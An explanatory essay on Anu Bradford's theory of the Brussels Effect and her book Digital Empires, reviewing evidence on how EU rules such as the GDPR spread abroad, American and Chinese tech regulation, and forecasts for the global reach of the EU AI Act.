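# Anu Bradford's The Brussels Effect and Digital Empires: how EU rules spread, and the test of the AI Act

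## The two books and the theory of the Brussels Effect

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through market forces, without treaties or coercion. Anu Bradford, a Finnish-American professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term in *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*. In a book of the same title, published by Oxford University Press in March 2020, Bradford argued that the EU was setting rules on chemicals, mergers and privacy for people who had no vote in European elections, even though many observers regarded it as a declining power. Her second book from the same press, *Digital Empires* (September 2023), compares the American, Chinese and European ways of regulating technology.

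*Foreign Affairs* named *The Brussels Effect* one of its best books of 2020 and put it on a 2022 list of "Books for the Century". The magazine's reviewer, Andrew Moravcsik, thought it might be "the single most important book on Europe's influence to appear in a decade". Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean translations followed between 2021 and 2025. *Digital Empires* made the *Financial Times* list of the best books of 2023 and won the 2024 Stein Rokkan Prize for Comparative Social Science Research. It has appeared in Spanish and Chinese, and Bradford's curriculum vitae of May 2026 lists four more translations as forthcoming. The theory has changed little since 2012. In a largely admiring review, *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, Patrin (2021) thought the first book added new evidence and an assessment of the future but little to the basic argument.

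Bradford's argument starts from the single market, where goods, services, capital and workers move between EU countries under common rules. The best-known digital example of the Brussels Effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

Suppose an American website has users in France. It must obey the GDPR in its dealings with them because the law covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU. The law's extraterritorial scope explains this compliance without any theory of markets, and compliance in Europe alone is not a Brussels Effect. If the site also gives the same protection to its users in Ohio, where no law requires it, that is a de facto Brussels Effect. If a government outside the EU passes a privacy law modelled on the GDPR, that is a de jure Brussels Effect.

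### The five conditions

Bradford's theory names five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules spread in this way. The first is a large market, and in a given industry the market's size relative to a firm's other outlets matters more than the EU's overall wealth. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, Bradford reasons that the EU's leverage over a firm grows with the share of sales the firm makes there, and shrinks if the firm can easily sell elsewhere. For example, the EU's directive on end-of-life vehicles regulates recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals in cars. Korean and Japanese carmakers had a strong presence in Europe and adjusted to the directive, but it hardly affected American manufacturers, which sold virtually no cars there.

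Regulatory capacity is the expertise, institutions and sanctions needed to write and enforce rules. A jurisdiction with a large market can't spread its rules without it. The most important sanction is the threat of exclusion from the market, but fines also help. Under the GDPR they can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2014 Bradford used this condition to explain why fast-growing Asian economies were not yet global regulators, since their institutions would take time to catch up with their output. The EU also lacked capacity in energy policy and corporate taxation, where member states had kept their powers, so it had few rules to export in those fields.

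Bradford makes a preference for strict rules a separate condition because a regulator may be able to write such rules without wanting to. A product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold under laxer ones, but not the reverse, so the strictest large regulator tends to set the standard that companies follow. Until the 1980s that regulator was often the United States, and European firms adjusted to American consumer and environmental rules. The positions then reversed, which Bradford attributes partly to legal culture. EU authorities may act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified a risk, whereas American agencies have to quantify it and show that the benefits of acting exceed the costs. The EU's preference for strict rules disappears where Europeans disagree, as they did over corporate tax. Ireland, whose rate was 12.5% at the time, opposed common rules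 that France, with a rate of 34%, endorsed.

The target of the rule must also be inelastic, meaning that it cannot easily move away. European shoppers will not emigrate because toys are less regulated in Singapore, so a toymaker who wants to sell to them has to meet European rules. Capital moves more easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could avoid the tax by moving their business to another financial centre. Bradford points out that much of the United States' recent rule-making had targeted finance, which is mobile, while much of the EU's had targeted consumer markets.

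With these four conditions in place, the EU can control what enters its own market. A global standard also requires non-divisibility, which means that keeping separate versions for separate markets is legally or technically impractical, or costs more than it saves. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about the book, Bradford said that this condition is analytically the most important in the theory.

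Legal non-divisibility is clearest in mergers. In 2001 the European Commission, the EU's executive, prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the US authorities had already cleared the deal, but two firms cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the prohibition ended the deal worldwide.

The technical form concerns products or services that engineers cannot easily split. Bradford's main example is data. She wrote in 2014 that Google had difficulty isolating its European data collection and so adjusted its global operations to the most demanding standard.

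The economic form depends on economies of scale. REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, applies to any company that wants to sell in the EU, and many American manufacturers found it too costly to develop separate products for separate markets. Dow Chemical announced that all its products would conform to REACH wherever they were sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated their cosmetics, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

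Bradford acknowledges cases where this condition fails. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and carmakers fit different emissions technology for different countries. An employer can pay European wages in Europe and lower wages elsewhere with almost no loss. Food is often divisible too, because tastes differ between countries. Genetically modified crops are a partial exception because farmers and shippers need separate fields, equipment, storage and containers to keep them apart from other crops. Some American farmers have preferred to grow only varieties that the EU approves.

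### A worked example

Suppose a firm earns 100 million a year from its EU sales, and adapting its product to a new EU rule costs 20 million. The firm adapts the product and stays in the EU. Selling the adapted version in the rest of the world would lose it 10 million, because that version is more expensive to make or less attractive to buyers, but keeping an unadapted version in production would cost 15 million. The firm therefore sells the adapted version worldwide, and the EU rule becomes its global standard. If keeping the second version cost only 3 million, the firm would sell both, and its products outside the EU would not change.

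More generally, write *E* for the EU earnings, *A* for the cost of adapting, *L* for the loss from selling the adapted version elsewhere and *D* for the cost of a second version. The firm stays in the EU if *E* is greater than *A* plus the smaller of *L* and *D*. If it stays, it sells one version worldwide when *L* is smaller than *D*. The American carmakers fail the first test because their *E* was close to zero. The second test does not include *E*, so doubling the firm's EU earnings to 200 million would not change its choice between one version and two. A rich market gives firms a reason to comply in Europe, but whether they apply the rule abroad depends on *L* and *D*.

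China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, yet Western platforms have not adopted them worldwide, which seems to conflict with the idea that the strictest rule wins. Bradford said in the 2021 interview that companies want to be associated with the values in EU rules but not with those behind Chinese censorship. Values are not among the five conditions, but the same arithmetic can include them as costs, because a platform that censored everyone to Chinese standards would lose users elsewhere and its *L* would be enormous. However, *L* then depends on what people abroad think of the rule, which is much harder to predict than the cost of a production line.

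### From company practice to foreign law

Firms that have adopted the EU standard can become advocates for it at home. Suppose the invented firm sells its adapted, more expensive product in its own country, against a local rival that has never exported and still makes the cheap version. Because the firm has already paid to comply, it has a reason to lobby its own government to impose the EU rule on everyone, which would make the rival pay too. If the lobbying succeeds, the de facto Brussels Effect becomes a de jure one. This sequence helps legislators because the largest companies already comply when the law takes effect.

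A firm that makes a separate version for the EU has no such motive to lobby for EU-style rules at home, because there it sells the same cheap product as its rivals. If separate versions are cheap to make, that prevents both the de facto effect and the spread of EU rules into foreign law through this kind of lobbying.

In the 2021 interview, Bradford added that foreign governments copy EU law because it is detailed, is available in several languages, and comes with technical assistance for countries whose agencies have less experience. The EU also writes regulatory demands into its trade agreements. Those agreements result from bargaining between governments, so a law adopted to satisfy one is weak evidence for a theory about markets.

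Bradford took the lobbying step from the political scientist David Vogel, who described a "California Effect" in the 1990s. California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules, and firms that want to sell there often find it cheapest to build everything to Californian standards. Those standards can then spread to other American states. Vogel's account already included market size, strictness and economies of scale. Bradford applied it globally and added regulatory capacity, inelastic targets, and the legal and technical forms of non-divisibility. The last two let the theory cover mergers as well as products such as shampoo.

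Bradford also differed from earlier work on what counts as influence. That work looked mainly for foreign governments that had formally tightened their laws, while she argued that EU rules can govern much of global business without any change in foreign law. She therefore disagreed with the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who had argued that great powers produce rival standards when they disagree. Bradford argued that the stricter power's rule prevails where the five conditions hold.

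### Are online services divisible?

The most damaging objection to applying the theory to the digital economy is that the fifth condition often fails there. Cohen (2024), in *Who's Rulin' Who?*, a review of *Digital Empires*, accepts the theory for hardware. When EU rules forced Apple to give up its own charging connector, the company moved to USB-C worldwide. But Cohen argues that digital platform services are different, because a company can reconfigure them for one region at relatively low cost. In her judgement, the GDPR had not meaningfully changed privacy policies for people outside Europe. She also points out that companies subject to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms, were making their services interoperable and their data portable only for European users.

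Bradford's account of technical non-divisibility supports the opposite conclusion. The GDPR requires "privacy by design", meaning that engineers must build data protection into a product from the start. Bradford argued in 2021 that this increasingly leads companies to design to a single standard, with the EU, as the strictest regulator, setting the defaults. But in 2014 she had conceded that non-divisibility gives companies an incentive to develop technology that divides more easily, and that the difficulty of separating internet searches by region might not last. Cohen's objection therefore disputes a fact about costs, not the theory's logic. In the terms of the worked example, Bradford took *D* for online services to be high, and Cohen says it is low.

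Jens Frankenreiter tracked almost 700 privacy policies on the sites of US online services for two years from November 2017, a period that includes when the GDPR took effect. Most of the services gave European consumers more protection than American consumers. Google and Facebook rolled out new policies worldwide, but according to a summary in ProMarket they were outliers, and they worded the policies so that some of the most consequential rights would not apply outside the EU. This is evidence against the theory, because people usually have those two companies in mind when they call the GDPR a global standard.

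A study of what websites do, rather than what their policies promise, gave the theory more support. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, whose abstract the trade outlet PYMNTS reprinted, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, sites cut their connections to outside web technology providers, especially connections that involved personal data. Sites that the law did not bind, because they catered to audiences outside the EU, also cut connections.

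More recent measurements show both patterns. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular sites appear from different countries. About 28% showed cookie banners (requests for consent to tracking) in every country, which the study treats as a moderate Brussels Effect. Other sites showed banners mainly in EU countries, or nowhere. Visitors in Germany and Spain encountered on average 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visitors outside the EU. If these sites had applied EU rules everywhere, that gap would be close to zero. The study calls the more common result a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU but not those elsewhere.

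One possible explanation is that in 2018 many site owners found it simplest to drop an outside provider for all visitors, and that sorting visitors by location has since become routine. This is a guess, because the studies cover different sites and measure different things. They do show that Cohen is right about a large share of online services, but that there are too many exceptions to dismiss.

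The theory has stronger support for physical goods. *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) reports a survey of 40 companies by the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, and the German business association wvib. Over two thirds said that their products had to meet EU product requirements, at least in part, when sold outside the EU. The sample is small, and the question covered both legal obligation and commercial habit, so some of these firms may only have been obeying local laws that resemble the EU's. On balance, 70% of the companies called this a disadvantage and 7.5% an advantage. This weighs against the claim by some politicians that the Brussels Effect benefits European industry, but not against Bradford's theory, since she never claimed that firms welcome the rules.

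### Tests of the de jure effect

The largest body of data on whether governments copy the EU is on competition law. Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, coded statutes from 126 countries up to 2010. They recorded which of 36 key provisions each law contained, such as a ban on price fixing or a duty to notify the authorities of mergers, and calculated how closely each country's pattern matched those of the EU and the United States. On their scale, 1 means an identical pattern and −1 an exactly opposite one. By 2010 the average match outside the EU was 0.32 with EU law and 0.17 with American law. Seventy-one countries had laws closer to the EU's, while 22 had laws closer to those of the United States.

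Countries might have written similar provisions because they solved similar problems in similar ways, so the team also searched for distinctive phrases from EU and American law, such as "significantly impede effective competition", which comes from the EU's merger rules. In 2010, 51% of the laws outside the EU contained EU phrases and no American ones, while 10% contained American phrases and no EU ones. Shared wording suggests copying, but the team calls it an imperfect indication and does not rule out that countries reached the same conclusions independently.

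The reasons governments chose the EU's model are even less clear, and the results give the market theory only limited support. The EU had signed 88 preferential trade agreements with outside countries, 64 of which required the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no competition statute until it negotiated its 1995 customs union with the EU, which required it to make its legislation compatible with the EU's. Bradford and colleagues list such agreements among the main causes, together with the Brussels Effect and the appeal of a detailed text that is easy to copy. Their data show that the EU's model prevailed over that of the United States, but do not measure how much lobbying by exporters contributed.

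Yannis Karagiannis has tested whether lobbying by firms spreads EU-style competition law. *The limits of passive power* (Karagiannis, 2025) examines Singapore, which others had cited as a model case of the Brussels Effect, and finds that the EU-like provisions in its competition law came from broader international exchanges. A related article by Karagiannis reports that Singapore adopted a competition law only when the United States made one a condition of their free trade agreement, and that Hong Kong resisted adopting one for nearly 15 years, until Beijing signalled its support. Firms in neither place had adopted EU standards or campaigned for EU-style rules. When Karagiannis tested the full sequence, from exposure to EU rules through lobbying to legislation, in India, Singapore and Ecuador, at least two necessary steps were missing in each country. These are only a few cases in one field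 of law, but earlier writers had offered them as evidence for the Brussels Effect, and competition law is where the effect should be easiest to find.

The evidence on technical standards, the specifications for things like plugs and building materials, is more mixed. In *Soft Power, Hard Standards*, an article forthcoming in the *Journal of World Trade* and reviewed by Claussen (2026) in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*, Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss examine African governments' rules on telecommunications equipment and construction materials. They use the notifications that World Trade Organization members must send one another when their technical rules depart from international standards. In telecommunications, variations on international standards accounted for more than half of the notifications and African standards for 34%. In construction, African standards led with 42%, followed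 by European ones with 26%. Cernat and Preuss conclude that the EU is ahead of China in the contest for influence over African rules. On these figures, though, European standards led in neither sector, and African governments were often writing their own.

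## Digital Empires and its three models of technology regulation

*Digital Empires* turns from the spread of EU rules to a contest between the United States, China and the EU. Bradford metaphorically calls them "digital empires" because each has the ambition and the means to shape how people far beyond its borders use technology. Each has its own model of regulation, based on a different idea of how much power companies, the state and individuals should have.

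### The three models

The American model is market-driven. It aims to promote innovation, free speech and an open internet, and largely leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. The clearest example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim cannot hold Facebook liable, because the law does not treat a platform as the source of what its users write. Facebook is also free to delete the post.

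Bradford argues that the American model's early success has undermined it. The tech companies grew so powerful that Americans stopped trusting them, but Congress has not managed to change the rules. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, she attributes this partly to lobbying. Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $34 million on federal lobbying in 2020 and over $55 million in 2021.

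China's model is state-driven. The government wants to lead the world in technology and also uses it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, which help keep the Communist Party in power. Competition cases show how closely companies follow the state. When the authorities acted against Alibaba and Meituan, two of the country's largest internet companies, both accepted responsibility at once and gave money to the state's strategic goals on top of paying their fines, according to *Liberal Democratic Values*, Montero Santos's review of the book. China's privacy and data security laws protect people from companies but not from the government.

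Bradford sees that oppression as the model's great fault, but she does not call the model ineffective. China built a thriving technology industry without political freedom, and she thinks this makes the model attractive to governments that want both growth and control.

The European model is rights-driven. It assumes that markets left alone will not protect privacy, democracy or fair competition, so legislators have to. The GDPR is its best-known law. The model has had strong political support; the European Parliament adopted the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11, with 31 abstentions. Bradford sees enforcement as the model's weakness, because the EU has been much better at writing rules than at making large companies change.

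The three models overlap in practice, and Bradford presents them that way. American venture capital helped build China's technology giants. *Review of Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* (Mishra, 2024) notes that the book also describes the United States abandoning its free-market principles for national security reasons, and the EU pursuing industrial policy in semiconductors and batteries.

### How each power exports its model

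The United States exports its model through private companies, whose products and services people use almost everywhere. China exports infrastructure, such as 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and city surveillance systems. Western governments warn that Beijing could collect data passing through this equipment. Bradford says that for many developing countries this is not a primary concern, because the equipment is good and affordable and nobody else is offering it. The EU exports regulation, largely through the Brussels Effect.

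One country can take all three exports because they belong to different layers of the digital economy. Its people may use American apps over Chinese networks under a privacy law modelled on the GDPR. Copying EU law does not free a country from dependence on American platforms or Chinese equipment. A long list of countries with GDPR-style laws is therefore weak evidence that Europe is winning the wider contest.

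Bradford uses India as an example of a government that chooses from each model. American companies have a huge presence there, and by Cohen's account Facebook has more subscribers in India than in the United States. India's privacy law closely follows the GDPR, but Bradford also sees a Chinese feature in its tough requirements to keep data inside the country. That description fits earlier drafts of the law better than the Digital Personal Data Protection Act that India passed in August 2023, which lets data leave unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country.

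China has influenced India more through ideas that India has borrowed than through infrastructure. India has repeatedly declined to join the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, and has banned more than 300 Chinese apps, including TikTok. So India shows that elements of all three models can coexist in one country, but it is a poor example of a country receiving all three exports together.

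### Horizontal and vertical battles

Bradford calls conflicts between governments horizontal battles. Her main example is the American effort to keep advanced computer chips from China. These chips provide the computing power that AI systems need, which also has military uses. The United States has therefore restricted exports of high-end chips, with help from Japan and important European manufacturers, and has limited American investment in China's chip industry. But no country can easily rebuild the whole supply chain at home, so a complete break would hurt both sides. Bradford expects periods of escalation and restraint to alternate in what she calls a "persistent, yet ultimately manageable, conflict".

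Vertical battles are between governments and technology companies. The EU has fought the largest platforms mainly with fines, which Bradford says the companies treat as a price of doing business in Europe. The Digital Markets Act instead makes these companies change their products. Google, for example, has to offer people with Android phones a choice of browser rather than steer them to its own. In 2023 Bradford called the act a big test case and said failure would erode the legitimacy of the whole European model.

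The two kinds of battle affect each other. TikTok and Huawei have fought Washington but do not fight Beijing, partly because American and Chinese law make conflicting demands on them. Companies with business on both sides also press governments to hold back. Leblond (2024), in *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*, counts this among the book's main contributions, since it explains why rivalry need not end in complete separation.

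Bradford warns that liberal democracy could lose either kind of battle. The United States and the EU could lose to China, or they could fail to control the technology companies. In the second case, people elsewhere might conclude that only authoritarian governments or the companies themselves can run a digital economy. When she gave this warning, Congress was not passing technology laws and the EU was not enforcing its own well, while China could both pass and enforce them. She proposed that the United States move towards the European model and lead a coalition of democracies with the EU.

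Leblond found this close to wishful thinking and asked what would happen if Donald Trump became president again. Montero Santos thought the book was not critical enough of European enforcement, and argued that the GDPR had not changed how digital companies work internally. Bradford has conceded most of this criticism. She has called GDPR enforcement deficient and accepts that the law cost small companies relatively more and so strengthened the large ones.

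### Do strict rules hold Europe back?

Critics of the European model say that it has kept Europe from developing a technology industry. Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, telling the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Nobody in the dispute denies that Europe is behind. Bradford's 2024 article cites estimates that European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies 73%. American companies also invested six times as much in AI as European ones.

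Bradford blames four other things:

- The single market is still fragmented for digital services, so a growing start-up meets different languages, cultures and legal barriers in 27 countries.
- Venture capital is scarce, and the EU has no integrated capital market in which young companies could raise money across borders.
- Bankruptcy law is punitive. Failure is often the end for a European founder, whereas in Silicon Valley founders fail and then raise more money.
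- Europe attracts too little foreign talent. More than half of American start-ups worth over $1 billion have an immigrant founder.

Repealing the GDPR would change none of these. Bradford said in 2023 that dropping the AI Act, then still a draft, would not produce a booming European AI industry either.

The article also argues that European digital regulation did not differ much from American regulation until about 2010, by which time Europe had already failed to produce leading companies. EU rules are also partly meant to unify the market, which should help innovation. The authorities have enforced the GDPR mostly against American companies, with little sign that these companies innovate less as a result.

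Tal Zarsky, one of the scholars whose work the article disputes, reviewed it for the online law journal Jotwell in March 2025. Zarsky found these arguments intriguing but thought each could be countered, and called the research on the GDPR inconclusive. Researchers can compare innovation before and after the law took effect, but they lack a proper control group. Some have found less cutting-edge innovation and more work on compliance products, while others have found effects that partly offset each other.

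One counterargument is that strict rules could still be widening the gap, even though the timing shows that they did not open it. The continued success of American giants under the GDPR is also weak evidence of how the law affects the small European companies that would have to grow into their rivals, and Bradford herself says that it burdened small companies more. Fragmentation, too, is partly a regulatory problem, although fixing it requires common rules, not necessarily laxer ones.

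Bradford's evidence shows that deregulation alone would not give Europe its own Google. It does not show that the rules have no drawbacks, and the article explicitly avoids claiming that digital regulation can never slow innovation. Montero Santos suggests that Bradford would have done better to argue that rules against disinformation, unfair competition and biased algorithms are worth having even if they do limit innovation. That argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on unsettled research. Cohen objects to treating regulation and innovation as opposites, since rules can also steer innovation, as European sustainability requirements have steered clean energy research.

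Political opinion has nevertheless shifted against Bradford's position. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a report from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a debate intensified by Europe's renewed concern with competitiveness. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

### What the reviewers disputed

Cohen's review names India as a missing fourth empire. India's approach centres on state-sponsored digital infrastructure. Aadhaar, a biometric identity system, is meant to give every citizen a unique identifier. The India Stack, a set of software interfaces, lets public agencies and private companies check people's identities and build payment services on top.

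Bradford had already answered this objection in October 2023, when the podcast host Justin Hendrix suggested India as a fourth empire. She agreed that India was large enough to develop its own vision, but she did not see Indian companies, technologies or regulations spreading abroad. Six months later, Cohen wrote that influential international bodies were promoting Indian infrastructure as a possible alternative to China's. Bradford's answer still held at the time, because this promotion did not mean that other countries had adopted the Indian systems. Her answer would fail if many of them did.

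Cohen also points out that India's Supreme Court has developed a rich theory of personal privacy, while its government orders platforms to remove posts that criticise it. This combination makes India hard to place in any of the three models. Leblond suggests that India could become a "non-aligned" pole, and Mishra expects Southeast Asian and African countries to develop models of their own.

Cohen argues that the United States government does more than stand back. Congress, for example, passed a law, Section 230, that gave companies a valuable immunity. She calls this approach neoliberalism, in which the state actively builds and supervises markets for the benefit of private business, and she finds it strange that the word never appears in Bradford's account. She also thinks Bradford neglects trade policy. The United States has long used trade agreements to protect the free flow of data across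 borders, and many more countries have signed free trade agreements with it than have received the EU's approval for unrestricted transfers of personal data. If Cohen is right, American influence may outlast the popularity of American platforms.

Cohen also disputes Bradford's view that the GDPR strongly influenced California's privacy law. That law leaves it to people to opt out of data sharing and gives them no enforceable right to limit the collection of their data.

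Cohen sees China as more of a pioneer in making rules than Bradford does. The EU was the first to complete a comprehensive AI law, but China's piecemeal rules already required companies to label AI-generated content and control the quality of training data. Other governments were seriously debating both ideas. This blurs the distinction between China as an exporter of equipment and Europe as an exporter of law. Leblond noticed a related gap in the book, which describes US battles with the EU and with China but none between the EU and China.

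Cohen's last objection concerns the book's focus on states. Bradford treats technology as something governments act upon, but Cohen argues that it has also changed how governments regulate. They increasingly rely on technical standards, outside auditors and companies' own transparency reports, which disclose only superficial information about how the systems work. Courts cannot review every decision to remove a post. On this account, a regulator may win its case and still be unable to tell whether the company has changed anything that matters. This explains weak enforcement better than small fines do, because larger fines would not help the regulator tell what had changed.

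### Is the United States still market-driven?

Bradford said in 2023 that the two American parties differed little in their approach to technology companies, and that a second Trump presidency would mainly make policy less predictable and cooperation with Europe harder. At first the new administration moved further towards the market. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that told AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that another order three days later effectively ended the testing requirements.

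The US government was also working to export the American model itself, rather than leaving this to companies. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an executive order of July 2025, set up a national effort to have other countries adopt American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". This government promotion fits Cohen's description of American policy better than Bradford's.

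The administration changed course in 2026 because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials saw it as a threat to national security. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Trump withdrew the first version of a new executive order over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

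The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order is more limited than Cameron (2026) suggested in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, which described it as giving the government up to 30 days to assess the most advanced models before release.

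The administration completed its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the arrangement licensing in all but name. This makes it harder to establish what happens in practice, and outsiders cannot check what a company risks by refusing.

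The government has other ways to apply pressure. Platformer reported in May that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. The administration had also tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose.

Federal law on new models is still market-driven, since the order leaves participation to the companies. The government's conduct is less so, now that security agencies take part in release decisions. But the United States has not moved towards the European model in the way Bradford hoped. The order's testing provisions deal with cyberattacks and give nobody a right to privacy or fair treatment. They extend the national security exception described in her book, which now covers the AI industry's most important products. The country has not become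 state-driven in her sense either, because the administration has had to defend its treatment of Anthropic in court.

The label also hides disagreement within the United States. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The Justice Department, meanwhile, has joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Members of both parties in Congress have drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

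Democrats made heavy gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for strict AI regulation among members of the new Congress. Any such bill would still have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation.

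## What the theory predicted for the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It works like EU product safety law, under which a company must show that a product meets requirements before selling it. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses. A spam filter faces no new duties. Software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system, so its provider must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee it. Providers usually assess their own compliance. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover.

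The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended use, but models such as the one behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, have no single intended use. Legislators therefore added separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, who must document how they built them. A model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

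The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages:

| Part of the Act | Examples | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Harmful manipulation, social scoring, most live facial recognition by police in public places | February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
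| High-risk systems, by use | Hiring, credit scoring, exam grading, border control | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Medical devices, machinery, toys | August 2027 |

The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

### A "GDPR for AI"

Even before the AI Act was drafted, European politicians wanted it to have worldwide influence. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, recall that in 2019 incoming Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "GDPR for AI". When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager said it was "spearheading the development of new global norms", as the Internet Governance Project reported. In 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced that the Act "can set a global standard for AI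 regulation". Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, quotes this announcement as evidence that officials had adopted Bradford's way of thinking.

Some lawmakers also cited the Brussels Effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, as Alex Engler pointed out in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). Siegmann and Anderljung add being first to Bradford's theory, whose five conditions don't include it. They argue that an early law makes other countries less likely to pass incompatible ones, and that companies that have already paid to comply have a reason to keep the EU standard. But lawmakers who act early have less experience to draw on, and Crum thinks this left the EU with an open-ended text that other countries would find hard to copy.

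### Which products would carry EU rules abroad?

The most detailed forecast was Siegmann and Anderljung's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They worked from the Commission's draft and asked, for each type of AI system, whether companies would sell the EU version elsewhere. They concluded that a de facto Brussels Effect was likely for parts of the Act. They used "Brussels Effect" for any spread of EU rules, including through negotiation and economic pressure, so their forecast covers more than Bradford's market theory.

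Two of her conditions, market size and regulatory capacity, caused little dispute. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world's AI market, and Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also thought the market too valuable for most large providers to leave. The Commission expected the rules to add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, although a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Both teams rated the EU's regulatory capacity highly overall, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that there would be enough staff to enforce the Act, since the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra people.

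Scholars disagreed more about strictness. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act to be stricter than any American law. Almada and Radu, who had the nearly final text, found it strict on prohibited uses, high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but not elsewhere. China, for example, already had tougher rules for the algorithms that recommend content online. A company whose low-risk system met the Act's requirements could therefore still break the law in another country.

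The AI Act only partly met the condition of an inelastic target. Almada and Radu note that a provider cannot escape the Act by moving abroad, because it applies whenever a system's output is used in the EU. But a provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by declaring, without an authority's approval, that its system is not high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung were more concerned about buyers outside Europe, who can choose a cheaper product that does not comply with EU rules.

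The main disagreement was over non-divisibility. In the earlier worked example, a firm sells one version worldwide if the loss from doing so (*L*) is smaller than the cost of keeping a second version (*D*). Siegmann and Anderljung argue that for AI, *D* depends on how early in development the two versions have to separate. If an EU rule requires different training data, the firm may have to train two systems, which is expensive, whereas a second version that only adds an on-screen notice costs almost nothing.

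For AI, *L* also includes costs that grow with the number of customers, such as the pay of people who oversee the system. But *L* can be negative. If hospitals in Australia trust a device more because it meets EU rules, the manufacturer gains by selling the EU version there, even if making a second version would cost nothing.

Medical devices were their strongest case. Manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide, and much of its development cost goes on studies of its safety and effectiveness. A second version would be very expensive if those studies had to be repeated. Engler also expected a clear Brussels Effect for AI in regulated products, because factories save money by making everything the same way.

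Crum takes the opposite view, that providers can easily adapt AI for different markets when it is built into cars or medical technology. Tesla provides some support for this in the case of cars. It complied with European rules by using a software update to cut back Autopilot's functions in Europe, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. For medical devices, Siegmann and Anderljung have the better argument, because Crum does not address the cost of repeating the studies. Even so, a manufacturer could switch off a feature in one region if that did not require new studies.

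The forecasts for software that manages workers were less certain. Siegmann and Anderljung call a de facto effect particularly likely for some of these systems in their summary, but in their detailed discussion they write that they are "unsure". Engler distinguishes between platforms and local software. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from one international network of users, so the company would find it hard to isolate a European version. A developer that builds separate CV-screening tools for different employers and languages could follow the Act for its European clients alone.

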